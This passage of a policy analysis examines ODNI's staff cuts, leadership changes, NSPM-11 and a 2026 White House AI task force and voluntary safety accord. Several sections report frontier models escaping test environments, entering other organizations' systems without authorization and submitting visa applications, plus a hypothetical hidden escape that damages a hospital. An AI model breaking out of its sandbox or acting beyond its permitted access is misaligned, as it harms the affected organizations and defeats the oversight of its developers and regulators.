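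A safety repair is harder to judge. A company might discover that its model sometimes takes actions nobody requested, and want to disable part of a deployed system immediately. Under NSPM-11 it would first need the government's approval, which could delay the repair. The government might have good reason to keep the system running, perhaps because officers in danger depend on it. The memorandum also requires that agencies be able to control the AI they use, so officials should be able to shut the system down themselves, but the company's engineers may recognize the fault sooner.

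The clause serves a sound purpose when it stops a company from secretly or suddenly interfering with a system in use. But its phrase "pattern of conduct" is vague enough that officials could also use it to punish a company for openly negotiating safety limits. The Director could reduce that risk by telling the intelligence agencies that a limit they accepted in a contract does not count as misconduct.

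Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits and write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The intelligence agencies have a practical interest in his question because they had tested Anthropic's Mythos on some of their most sensitive systems.

### Clayton's commitments

Before Clayton's confirmation, Senator Warner asked him three written questions about AI in the Senate Intelligence Committee questionnaire. Clayton answered with an unqualified "Yes" when asked whether he would comply fully with section 3334m and the related parts of Public Law 119-60. He also promised a robust testing program, particularly for cases where an AI output is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects privacy, civil liberties or human life. He said he would not penalize AI suppliers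 for their or their employees' political or ideological views.

Clayton made the last two promises "consistent with applicable law and policy", and NSPM-11 is part of that policy. If he ended a contract because a company's employees had campaigned against Trump, he would plainly break his word. If he ended it because the company refused to let an agency use its model for domestic surveillance, he could argue that he was responding to its conduct. The company could answer that its conduct followed from its views about what AI should do, and Warner's question does not settle who would be right.

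Section 6603 of Public Law 119-60 states that its new provisions do not authorize intelligence officials to direct a supplier to make a model favor a particular viewpoint. This does not stop officials from using another authority to do so, and it does not cover a decision to stop buying from the supplier.

Clayton's promise on testing should be easier to check, because the law requires standards that the intelligence committees can ask to see. In a written answer to Senator Michael Bennet, he said AI could greatly help sort large amounts of information, but could also reflect bias, invent facts or create "a false sense of confidence" unless agencies tested it rigorously and kept evaluating it. He called it an aid to analysts and not a replacement for them. His commitment will be hardest to keep when an agency wants a new frontier model quickly, as NSPM-11 encourages, but has not finished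 testing it.

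## How the office shrank and changed leaders

ODNI needs staff to write testing standards for AI and to combine the agencies' assessments of foreign models, but its staff fell from about 2,000 when Trump returned to office in January 2025 to little more than half that by late July 2026. It also had three leaders in under seven weeks that summer. Gabbard served until June 19, Bill Pulte then became acting Director, and Clayton took over on August 3.

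### Gabbard's plan

Gabbard announced a reorganization called "ODNI 2.0" on August 20, 2025. She promised to shrink the office by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year, according to an ODNI news release (2025). ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan gives the reduction as "nearly 50%". Officials gave reporters figures that imply a smaller cut. The office had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and about 1,500 by mid-August, and would end up with about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Defense One (2025) put the total cut at about 35 percent.

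The promised savings are harder to check. In the fact sheet, ODNI gave savings figures for only four of the changes to its units. These add up to $86 million a year, about an eighth of the promised $700 million. That total is more than the unclassified amount that Congress later authorized for the Director's management account. Much of ODNI's staff is also on loan from other agencies, and sending a CIA officer back to the CIA saves taxpayers little unless the CIA then cuts a job.

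| Unit | Subject | Announced change | Claimed yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Hacking and other cyber threats | Core work moves to the National Intelligence Council and the Mission Integration directorate | $10 million |
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | Weapons of mass destruction; biological threats | Core work moves to the council and the directorate | $29 million |
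| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Foreign propaganda and election interference | Core work moves to the council and the directorate | $7 million |
| National Intelligence University | Education of intelligence officers | Programs move to the National Defense University | $40 million |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Foreign spies | Stays, with a focus on security clearances, counterintelligence threats and leaks | None given |
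| Strategic Futures Group | Long-range forecasts | Closes | None given |
| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity | Research | Stays, but turns from long-term concepts to near-term problems | None given |

The fact sheet does not mention AI, but the mergers affect how the government would learn that someone was misusing a frontier model for hacking, biological weapons or propaganda. ODNI argued that the National Intelligence Council already followed all three subjects and that the separate centers were redundant. That could be right, since one council might assess a model that is good at both hacking and biology more coherently than two centers would. But the argument depends on the council having enough analysts to take on the work.

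ODNI also justified folding in the biosecurity center by saying that acting on global health problems falls well outside its mission. This is a fair objection to some of the center's work during the COVID-19 pandemic. But whether a terrorist could design a pathogen with an AI model is a question about weapons, and the objection doesn't settle who should study it.

The plan also reduced ODNI's work on the more distant future. ODNI accused the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a report on global trends every four years, of pushing a partisan agenda. Even if the accusation was fair, ODNI could have replaced the group's leaders and kept the forecasting. AI changes so quickly that an office that studies only near-term gaps may end up prepared for outdated models.

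Gabbard carried out at least part of the plan. Many of the influence center's responsibilities went to the council and the counterintelligence center, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats*, and an official from each later shared the job of coordinating intelligence on threats to the midterm elections. It is less clear how much of the cyber and biosecurity centers' work continued after the move. ODNI had about 1,300 staff when Gabbard left, which matches the number officials had given reporters. The cut of more than 40 percent that she had publicly promised would have left fewer than 1,200.

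### Six weeks under Pulte

Gabbard resigned in May 2026 because her husband had cancer, and her last day was June 19. In early June, Trump picked Pulte to act in her place. Pulte had no national security experience. He ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage market, and kept that job while he led ODNI. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) recounts that Trump told the Wall Street Journal that an acting director is "less shackled" and encouraged Pulte to start dismissals before a permanent Director arrived. Julia Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked in Trump's White House until 2025, and Michael Feinberg is a former FBI counterintelligence official.

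Within days, Pulte had removed about 50 people, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Most of them kept a government job. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* cites a source who said the people affected had no tasks or outdated ones.

That explanation is harder to accept for the National Intelligence Council. Curlee and Feinberg count at least 21 career staff whom Pulte dismissed from the council. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) cites a Washington Post figure of about 20, which includes people who chose to leave. They included the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. ODNI also put the council's top official on leave. Ten months earlier, ODNI had justified merging the cyber, biosecurity and influence centers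 by citing the council's expertise.

The National Counterterrorism Center, ODNI's largest component, lost few people, although Politico reported that Pulte had asked for a list of about 300 people there who could be dismissed.

The exact size of ODNI's staff is classified, so the public figures are estimates from officials and congressional aides:

| Date | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2,000 |
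| Mid-August 2025 | 1,500 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1,300 |
| Late July 2026, before Pulte's last round of cuts | A little over 1,000 |

On July 28, Pulte posted that he was carrying out a fifth and "near final" round of terminations, which he called "an approximately 30% Staff Reduction from Weeks Ago". He did not disclose how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). The Record described this as a new 30 percent cut, which would have left roughly 750 people. CNN understood it as the total for all five rounds, which would have left about 900 (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*). The words "from Weeks Ago" fit CNN's reading better, but CNN could not confirm the figure. A spokeswoman for Warner said that Pulte had declined to give the Senate Intelligence Committee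 the information it needed to check the figure.

### Clayton's confirmation

Trump nominated Clayton in June, under pressure from Congress to replace Pulte. Hours before the Senate Intelligence Committee was due to consider the nomination, Trump told Clayton not to appear. He said Pulte would stay until the Senate confirmed someone to take over Clayton's job as a prosecutor in Manhattan. Trump was also demanding that Congress pass an unrelated voter ID bill along with any renewal of Section 702, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026).

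The committee eventually held Clayton's hearing on July 15 and approved him on July 21 by 9 votes to 8. The full Senate confirmed him on July 28 by 51 to 47, with no Democratic votes in favor. Nine years earlier, it had voted 61 to 37 to confirm him as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The law requires anyone nominated as Director to have "extensive national security expertise". It does not define the phrase, so in practice the Senate decides what it means. The requirement did not apply to Pulte because Trump never nominated him.

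In his written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Clayton relied on a broad idea of national security that includes economic security, financial integrity and critical infrastructure. As a prosecutor, he had overseen terrorism and espionage cases. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission from May 2017 to December 2020, he had worked on the risks of investing in China and helped prepare a presidential working group's July 2020 report on Chinese companies. He acknowledged that he had dealt with national security at the commission only "episodically" and that he had "not directly managed intelligence activities".

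Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, called Jay Clayton "highly qualified" and said Clayton had worked closely with the intelligence agencies to jail people who threatened the country, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Lillis and colleagues describe Clayton's formal experience in intelligence as limited.

Clayton's definition is too broad, since it would qualify almost any senior financial regulator. His espionage and terrorism cases are better evidence, because they gave him experience with using intelligence and with the rules on foreign spies inside the United States, which matter if someone steals a model. But he had been in that job for only about a year and a half, so it is debatable whether his experience is "extensive", and it is certainly less than a career in the field.

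He does not mention AI in his answers about his qualifications. The closest things in his background are an engineering degree and the cybersecurity practice he founded at his law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell.

The public argument over Clayton was mostly about the 2020 election and subpoenas of New York Times reporters. Democrats objected that he would say only that Joe Biden had been "certified" as the winner, and they pressed him about the subpoenas. Warner, who said he liked Clayton and had worked well with him before, was "bitterly disappointed" by the hearing but still called him a "vast improvement" on Pulte. The election question has some bearing on the job, because a Director who avoids a fact that the President dislikes might do the same with an intelligence assessment.

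### Was the office too big?

People in both parties thought ODNI was too large before Pulte arrived. Clayton told the committee that the office was not working as Congress had envisioned, though he declined to say how large it should be until he had reviewed it. Mike Casey, a former head of ODNI's counterintelligence center and, before that, the committee's Democratic staff director, agreed that some parts had grown too large. Even Curlee and Feinberg, who harshly criticize Gabbard and Pulte, call the office's past impact "at best, modest" and note that many of its directives only tell the agencies to write their own policies.

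If the Director's job is to coordinate, a big staff can make that harder. Each new center tends to repeat work that the CIA or the FBI already does, and it borrows their experienced officers to do it. John Sipher, a former CIA station chief, wants to dismantle ODNI altogether. He argues that it has become another place where officials can distort intelligence for partisan purposes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

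Casey complained about how the administration made the cuts. "They haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people," he told CNN. Congress had not reduced the Director's duties to match, and in December 2025 it added some, including the testing standards for AI. Trump gave the Director more AI work in NSPM-11 at about the time he chose Pulte to shrink the office.

Curlee and Feinberg warned in early July that Pulte might use the office against the President's opponents or to interfere in the midterms. Three weeks later, Lillis and colleagues reported that the worst of these fears had not come true. The loss of expertise is better documented, at least at the council. A China analyst who returns to the CIA still works for the government, but no longer reconciles the CIA's view of a Chinese laboratory with the NSA's. Casey also pointed out that ODNI has unusual authority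 to combine foreign and domestic intelligence, which could matter a great deal if the theft of a model left evidence both in the US and abroad.

ODNI could probably have done its coordinating with fewer people, as supporters of a smaller office argue. But that doesn't justify removing the council's senior analysts, because Congress created the office to coordinate assessments, and most of that work happens in the council.

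### What is left for technical work on AI

ODNI has kept its senior technology posts, but one person holds several of them. Allison Curran, the intelligence community's chief AI officer, is also ODNI's director for science and technology and its deputy for policy and capabilities, according to ODNI. She is a chemist by training and has worked on emerging technology at the White House. Holding all three jobs may help her turn technical advice into policy quickly, but it also gives her less time for AI and leaves nobody at her level to challenge her judgment on it.

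The Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies seems, from its name, well suited to work on frontier models. Its director, Ricky Gill, is a lawyer and former White House official for South and Central Asia. The office supports investment security and the agencies' technology needs, but it also has to advance the administration's commercial policy goals, which could discourage it from examining an American company's model skeptically.

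Neither post gives the number of people at ODNI who can read a model evaluation and spot a flaw in it. The NSA is responsible for testing models, so ODNI doesn't need a testing laboratory, but it does need a few specialists who can tell when the NSA and the CIA have reached different conclusions because they tested a model differently. A dozen good ones might be enough. The office lost almost half its staff, but the published totals don't show whether it has these specialists or whether any were among those who left.

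Clayton has begun to reverse some of his predecessors' decisions. By late October he had disbanded a team Gabbard set up to declassify old files, installed a new chief operating officer and canceled a private dining room planned under Pulte, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). Palmer writes that Clayton wants to return the office to "traditional" functions such as coordinating the agencies, although Trump had by then also given him the White House task force on AI.

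In November, NBC News reported that Clayton was asking some former staff to come back, starting with those whom ODNI had returned to their own agencies, according to Lynch in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*. This should be faster than hiring and training new people. But they would be leaving secure jobs for an office that, as of July, Cotton still wanted to shrink further. A US official told CNN that month that people there were "living in fear of the next round of cuts".

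## The White House task force on AI led by the Director

On October 4, 2026, Trump gave Clayton a second job as head of the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton had been Director for two months, and his office had lost almost half its staff. In the new job he would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Director's three statutory duties do not include making policy on either subject, so nearly everything Clayton does in this job depends on the President's backing and on powers that belong to other officials.

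### Why Trump created it

By September, three leading AI companies had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during an evaluation and entered other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together to allow more time to evaluate new models properly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

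In a Reuters/Ipsos public opinion poll from mid-September, 73 percent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures and describes local opposition to data centers as a problem for Republicans before the November midterms.

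On September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed a voluntary safety accord with six of them. He told reporters that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools and that he would soon name someone to lead AI policy. Five days later he announced the task force. It may have replaced the proposed board, although Trump gave it a milder role, which was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

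### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page of text and a page of signatures. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company xAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
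2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The design closely resembles financial auditing at large American companies, which Clayton knows well from the Securities and Exchange Commission. But Congress put legal force behind financial auditing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives must certify their companies' accounts, and a special oversight board inspects the auditors. Nobody licenses AI auditors, and no settled standard exists for what they should test. For now, the AI companies will largely write the standards themselves, at regular meetings they have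 agreed to hold.

Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the accord has no penalties or timeline. A company could sign it in 2026, hire its first outside auditor in 2029 and still claim to have complied. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and nobody asked any European company to sign.

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Unlike a constitution, however, it is a page of general statements about what companies "should" do, which a court would struggle to enforce. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

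The accord could still do some good. An outside auditor may notice a weakness that the company's engineers have come to accept, and board members who receive a written warning will find it harder to claim they knew nothing. But all the reports in the four layers stay inside the company. If the company in the hypothetical case of the escaped model had followed the accord perfectly, its board would have learned of the escape, but the government might not have.

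### Who is on the task force

Riley, Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, and Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) between them name nine people and most of their assignments:

| Person | Main position | Part in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; leads the working group on the accord with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross |
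| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Vice chair; leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair; leads the committee on critical infrastructure |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | Vice chair; leads the committee on reporting and response |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Member |
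| Pete Hegseth | Secretary of Defense | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Secretary of the Treasury | Member |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist; White House AI czar until March 2026 | Leads a study of AI risk |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former Secretary of State | Outside adviser |

Riley describes Sacks as an adviser from outside the government, while Ruberry counts him as a member of the group. Whether he is a member makes little difference to the group's legal power, because a private citizen has none to add.

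Some of the assignments are odd. Kupor leads the work on critical infrastructure, but his agency manages the federal workforce and has no authority over power grids or water systems. CISA, which helps protect them, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary is not among the nine people named.

The Attorney General and the Secretary of Commerce are also missing from the list. Clayton told CNBC that the government would act against wrongdoing by AI companies through the FTC or the Justice Department. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has much of the government's model-testing experience outside the NSA. It also controls exports, a power the government used in June to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Clayton can consult both departments, but neither has a named representative when the group decides what to recommend.

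### The charter and the 120 days

Under the charter, as Riley quotes it, the group must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society", where SI stands for super intelligence, while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" that would hold back innovation and competition. Within 120 days, it must report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report will also cover how the government handles companies' disclosures of security breaches and recommend ways for agencies to respond better with their existing powers.

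Limiting recommendations to existing powers allows quick action, because agencies can change how they use a power without waiting for Congress. But it also rules out recommending new laws. If Michael's committee found that no agency can require a company to report an escaped model, the natural recommendation would be a law requiring such reports, but the committee could only recommend instead that agencies urge companies more strongly to report voluntarily.

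Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to supervise it. The charter warns of capture only alongside overregulation. That concern is reasonable, since large AI companies might welcome expensive rules that small rivals could not afford to follow. But the charter omits the risk that companies will capture a voluntary system, which is probably easier, since under the accord they help write the standards. Companies also have other ways to gain influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, though this doesn't show that they received anything in return.

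It is unclear when the 120 days end. Counted from Trump's announcement, they end on February 1, 2027. The task force formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from that day, which gives February 12.

It is less clear whether the task force will continue after its report. According to a White House summary of the meeting cited by Reuters, officials established the group itself for 120 days. If that means it expires when the report is due, Clayton's formal role in domestic AI policy could end in February unless Trump extends it. Companies that dislike the recommendations would then have a good reason to wait.

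### Authority from Congress and authority from the President

Clayton now has authority both as Director and as head of the task force. Congress gives every Director statutory authority, so he could go on setting intelligence priorities even if Trump disbanded the task force.

Trump delegated authority over the task force to Clayton, and he can narrow it, hand it to Vance or end it with another social media post. The next Director would not inherit it. When Clayton asks an official for help, the official has to consider how strongly Trump supports the request, much as officials watched to see who left the Oval Office last when McConnell was Director.

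A president can delegate only powers that he has. When Congress gives a power to the President, section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code lets him delegate it to agency heads and other Senate-confirmed officials. He must do so in writing and publish the delegation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

President Biden used one such power on AI companies in October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allowed the President to demand certain information from industry, he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Critics argued that he had stretched a law meant for defense supplies, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president who wanted the Director to collect such reports could look for a similar basis in current law, but would then have to defend it in court.

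Trump had not said what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and Stan describes it as having no statutory authority and no budget. That leaves it able to call meetings, make recommendations and ask members to use their own powers.

A company that wants government contracts and export permission will find it hard to refuse an invitation from the task force. But Clayton, the chair, can't order Ferguson, a vice chair, to sue a company, because under the Federal Trade Commission Act the commission votes on whether to bring a case. The task force is also limited by its lack of a budget, since Congress appropriated ODNI's money for intelligence work, not for consulting churches and consumer groups about AI.

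The President has more freedom in foreign affairs. He can choose who speaks for the United States in talks with China about AI, so he could send Clayton without any change in the law. Even if he sent someone else, Clayton could, as Director, brief the negotiators on what the agencies know about Chinese laboratories. Neither role would let Clayton promise Beijing that an American company will limit its models, unless some existing law allows the government to require it.

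### A worked case: a company breaks the accord

Suppose the company that hid its model's escape had signed the accord. Before a product launch, its executives dismissed the outside auditor to save time. They did not tell the board about the escape, and they left up a web page saying that an independent auditor regularly checks the company's safety controls. Months later, an engineer revealed everything, including that the escaped model had damaged a hospital's computer system.

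The executives broke the accord by dismissing the auditor and hiding the escape from the board. Hiding it from the government does not clearly violate any of the four layers. No member of the task force can punish the company for breaking the accord itself, so each would need to find a law that the same conduct violates.

The FTC, Ferguson's agency, has the best case. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the false page about the auditor fits that definition well. The signature on the accord would be much weaker evidence by itself, because a statement about what companies should do is not a claim that this company is doing it.

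The commission could also argue that the company's poor controls were unfair. It would have to show that they caused substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid, and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed it. The hospital could hardly have protected itself against a model it had never heard of. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this argument against the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security. Whether a court would extend it to poor control of an AI model is an open question, but it would not be a large step.

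The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its most direct way to recover customers' money in court. But it can obtain an order requiring the company to change its behavior. Its data security orders have often required companies to undergo outside assessments over a 20-year period, and a company that breaks such an order can be fined. A similar order here would make the accord's outside audit a legal duty for this one company.

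The Justice Department would have trouble prosecuting anyone for the escape itself. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally break into computers or knowingly cause damage, and nobody at the company meant the model to do either. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if Clayton's working group had asked the executives about incidents and the executives had knowingly lied. The executives could have declined to answer, but deliberately making a false statement to federal officials about a matter within the officials' authority is a crime.

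**The government as a customer.** Clayton and Hegseth could consider the contract-ending clause in NSPM-11, which also covers other agency heads, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). One hidden escape may not be the repeated pattern the clause requires, and the memorandum's policy differs from the accord. A simpler option is for the CIA to end its own contract with the company for convenience. That would cost the company money, but it would not make the escaped model safer for the public.

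Bessent, Kupor and Vance have no obvious power to use. The fastest tool would probably be the Commerce Department's export controls, as Anthropic's experience in June showed, but the department would need a reason related to foreign access to the model.

If a company that had refused to sign the accord did the same things, the legal result would be almost the same. The false web page would still be deceptive, the hospital would still have been injured, and the CIA could still buy from another company. The accord's main legal effect is to encourage companies to make public claims about their safety work that the FTC can later check.

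### The first meeting and the first warning

At the October 15 meeting, the task force set up the three committees and the working group on the accord. Clayton told CNBC the next day that they had "set out a protocol and a path" for putting the accord into practice and staying in contact with the leading laboratories. The Labor Department will handle effects on jobs and the economy. Stan, citing Bloomberg's report of a White House account, writes that the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

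They also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, probably the same study that Clayton said Sacks would lead. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dangerous uses of civilian technology, and "model control and accountability", a wider range than the NSA's cyber tests. To cover the last subject properly, the advisers will have to consider models that act against their developers' intentions. But a study cannot replace testing individual models, and developers may release several new ones before the advisers finish.

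The task force had its first case that week, according to Stan. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The four leaders warned AI companies that they would not put up with late notification, poor repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". They had no general law to back this up, and the accord sets no deadline for deciding whether a notification is late.

Michael's committee is supposed to fill some of this gap. According to the White House, it will review and develop ways for laboratories to give the government early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) If companies used such a system, the government would have one place to collect the scattered signs of an accident like the hypothetical escape. It would also go well beyond the accord, under which the companies agreed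 to report problems to their own boards.

Companies have reason to be careful about what they report, because a frank account of an accident sent to Michael might also give evidence to Ferguson, the vice chair. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments, and Stan wrote on October 4 that formal demands were expected within weeks. American aviation deals with this conflict by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports of safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to use those reports to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes. Michael's committee could adopt a similar rule for prompt and honest reports, and leave Ferguson free to pursue companies that hide problems.

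The FTC is also investigating METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. There may be good grounds for the investigation, but companies will need independent evaluators like METR for the accord's third layer. If outside evaluators expect that an accident during a test will lead the federal government to investigate them, fewer may want to run the riskiest tests.

### The argument over slowing down

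Clayton had rejected Amodei's proposal before Trump appointed him. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said on CNBC. He later told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Trump has also resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Gold reported on October 19 that early opinion of Clayton in Washington was mostly favorable. But after two weeks, people could judge only how he ran the task force, not whether it had made any model safer.

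The case for leaving safety to the companies is that they know their models best and can change a control overnight, while a detailed federal rule might be out of date within months. Leaving safety to them also keeps officials from favoring the firms with the best lobbyists. But like voluntary testing, this approach works poorly for the company with the most to hide. Three of the signatories have disclosed accidents, which is to their credit, but the public cannot tell whether the other three had none or did not report them.

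The disagreement about speed is partly about how long a slowdown would last. Just Security estimates that China has trailed the United States by about seven months on average. A three-week delay to test a model that had broken out of its test environment would use up little of that lead, while a six-month pause could use up nearly all of it. Clayton's objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against extra time to test a particular model. As Director, he also oversees the agencies that estimate how far behind the Chinese laboratories are, so he needs that estimate to be right whether or not it supports his policy.

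## Whether an intelligence chief should also make AI policy

As Director, Clayton tells the President what the intelligence agencies know about foreign AI, but he also heads the task force and recommends what the government should do about AI in general. American intelligence officers have tried to keep intelligence separate from policymaking since the early Cold War, because an official who has publicly backed a policy has a reason to dislike evidence against it.

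### From Sherman Kent to Directive 203

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had served in wartime intelligence, gave the classic statement of the principle in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He argued that intelligence should be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but not "so close that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgment". People who cite Kent to support a strict separation tend to forget that he thought too much distance was the greater danger. Analysts who never talk to policymakers can be objective and still work on questions that policymakers don't need answered.

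Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that analysts cannot be useful without getting close to the questions policymakers are fighting over, and that this brings some risk of politicization (bending an assessment to suit a policy). His Columbia colleague Robert Jervis explained in 2010 that the two groups clash even when everyone is honest, because leaders have to sound certain to win support for a policy while analysts keep adding doubts. By this reasoning, a Director who leads AI policy has to sound certain about it while remaining responsible for raising doubts.

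Congress wrote the principle of independent analysis into the 2004 law that created the office. Section 1019 requires the Director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished assessments are timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Section 1020 requires the Director to name someone at ODNI, the analytic ombudsman, to hear its analysts' complaints about bias or politicization.

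Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI reissued in 2015, turns these duties into working rules. Analysts must not let "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence their judgments. They must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from what they wrote before. The directive also defines some words, such as "likely", which means a 55 to 80 percent chance.

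In his opening remarks at his confirmation hearing, Clayton described the Director's mission in nearly the same words as the 2004 law (*Statement of Jay Clayton*, 2026). But neither that law nor Directive 203 stops a Director from also taking a policy job. They govern how analysts write assessments and let the President decide what else the Director does.

### The objection, step by step

The case against combining the jobs runs as follows:

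1. Assessments are useful only if they are independent of policy.
2. A Director who leads AI policy has a stake in how analysts judge the risks of AI.
3. Analysts know this.
4. Therefore their judgments may bend toward his policy.

The opening premise is too strong. People often learn from an interested party, such as a company describing its own product, because they can check what it says against other evidence. But readers of secret intelligence usually can't check it. A senator who reads that a Chinese laboratory is five months behind has no second source to consult. Independence therefore matters more here than in most kinds of expert advice, and this weaker claim is enough for the argument.

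Clayton has a stake in the intelligence assessments of AI risk. If the task force recommends leaving safety mostly to the companies and a serious accident follows, people will blame him. An assessment that the accident was likely would make his recommendation look careless.

The obvious precedent for an intelligence chief who also makes policy is William Casey, whom Ronald Reagan appointed Director of Central Intelligence in 1981. Casey had managed Reagan's election campaign, and as director he sat in the cabinet and pushed hard for the administration's policies in Central America. John Horton, the senior analyst for Latin America, resigned in 1984 and said Casey had pressed him to make an estimate on Mexico more alarming than the evidence justified. Secretary of State George Shultz later told Congress's Iran-Contra investigators that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some of the intelligence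 he received. He thought people who carry out a policy are too tempted to select information that favors it.

People still disagree about how much Casey distorted analysis. Robert Gates, who had run the CIA's analysis under him, denied at his 1991 confirmation hearings that the two of them had slanted it, and former colleagues testified on both sides. Casey also ran the CIA, so he could argue with its analysts over a draft. Clayton doesn't run the CIA, and most of the analysts who study foreign AI don't work for him. His direct influence is greatest at the National Intelligence Council, which is part of his office.

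The council's analysts also have the most reason to notice what their Director wants. In April 2025 the council assessed that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. Trump had claimed the opposite a few weeks earlier to justify deporting alleged members under a wartime law. Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the assessment against her or Trump, according to emails reported by the New York Times. The analysts kept their main conclusion. In May, about a week after the assessment became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. ODNI said she was ending the politicization of intelligence.

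The timing does not prove why she dismissed them, but any analyst at the council could conclude that it was for contradicting policy. The episode complicates both sides of the argument about Clayton. The analysts did not give in to pressure, which counts against the last step. Yet Gabbard had no immigration portfolio, so a Director evidently does not need to lead a policy to pressure people who contradict it. The same worry arose over Pulte, who led no AI task force. Senator Warner's office (2026) objected in June that his appointment raised "serious concerns about the politicization of intelligence".

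The task force therefore adds to an existing problem, because every Director serves a President with policies to defend, and Clayton now also has a policy of his own.

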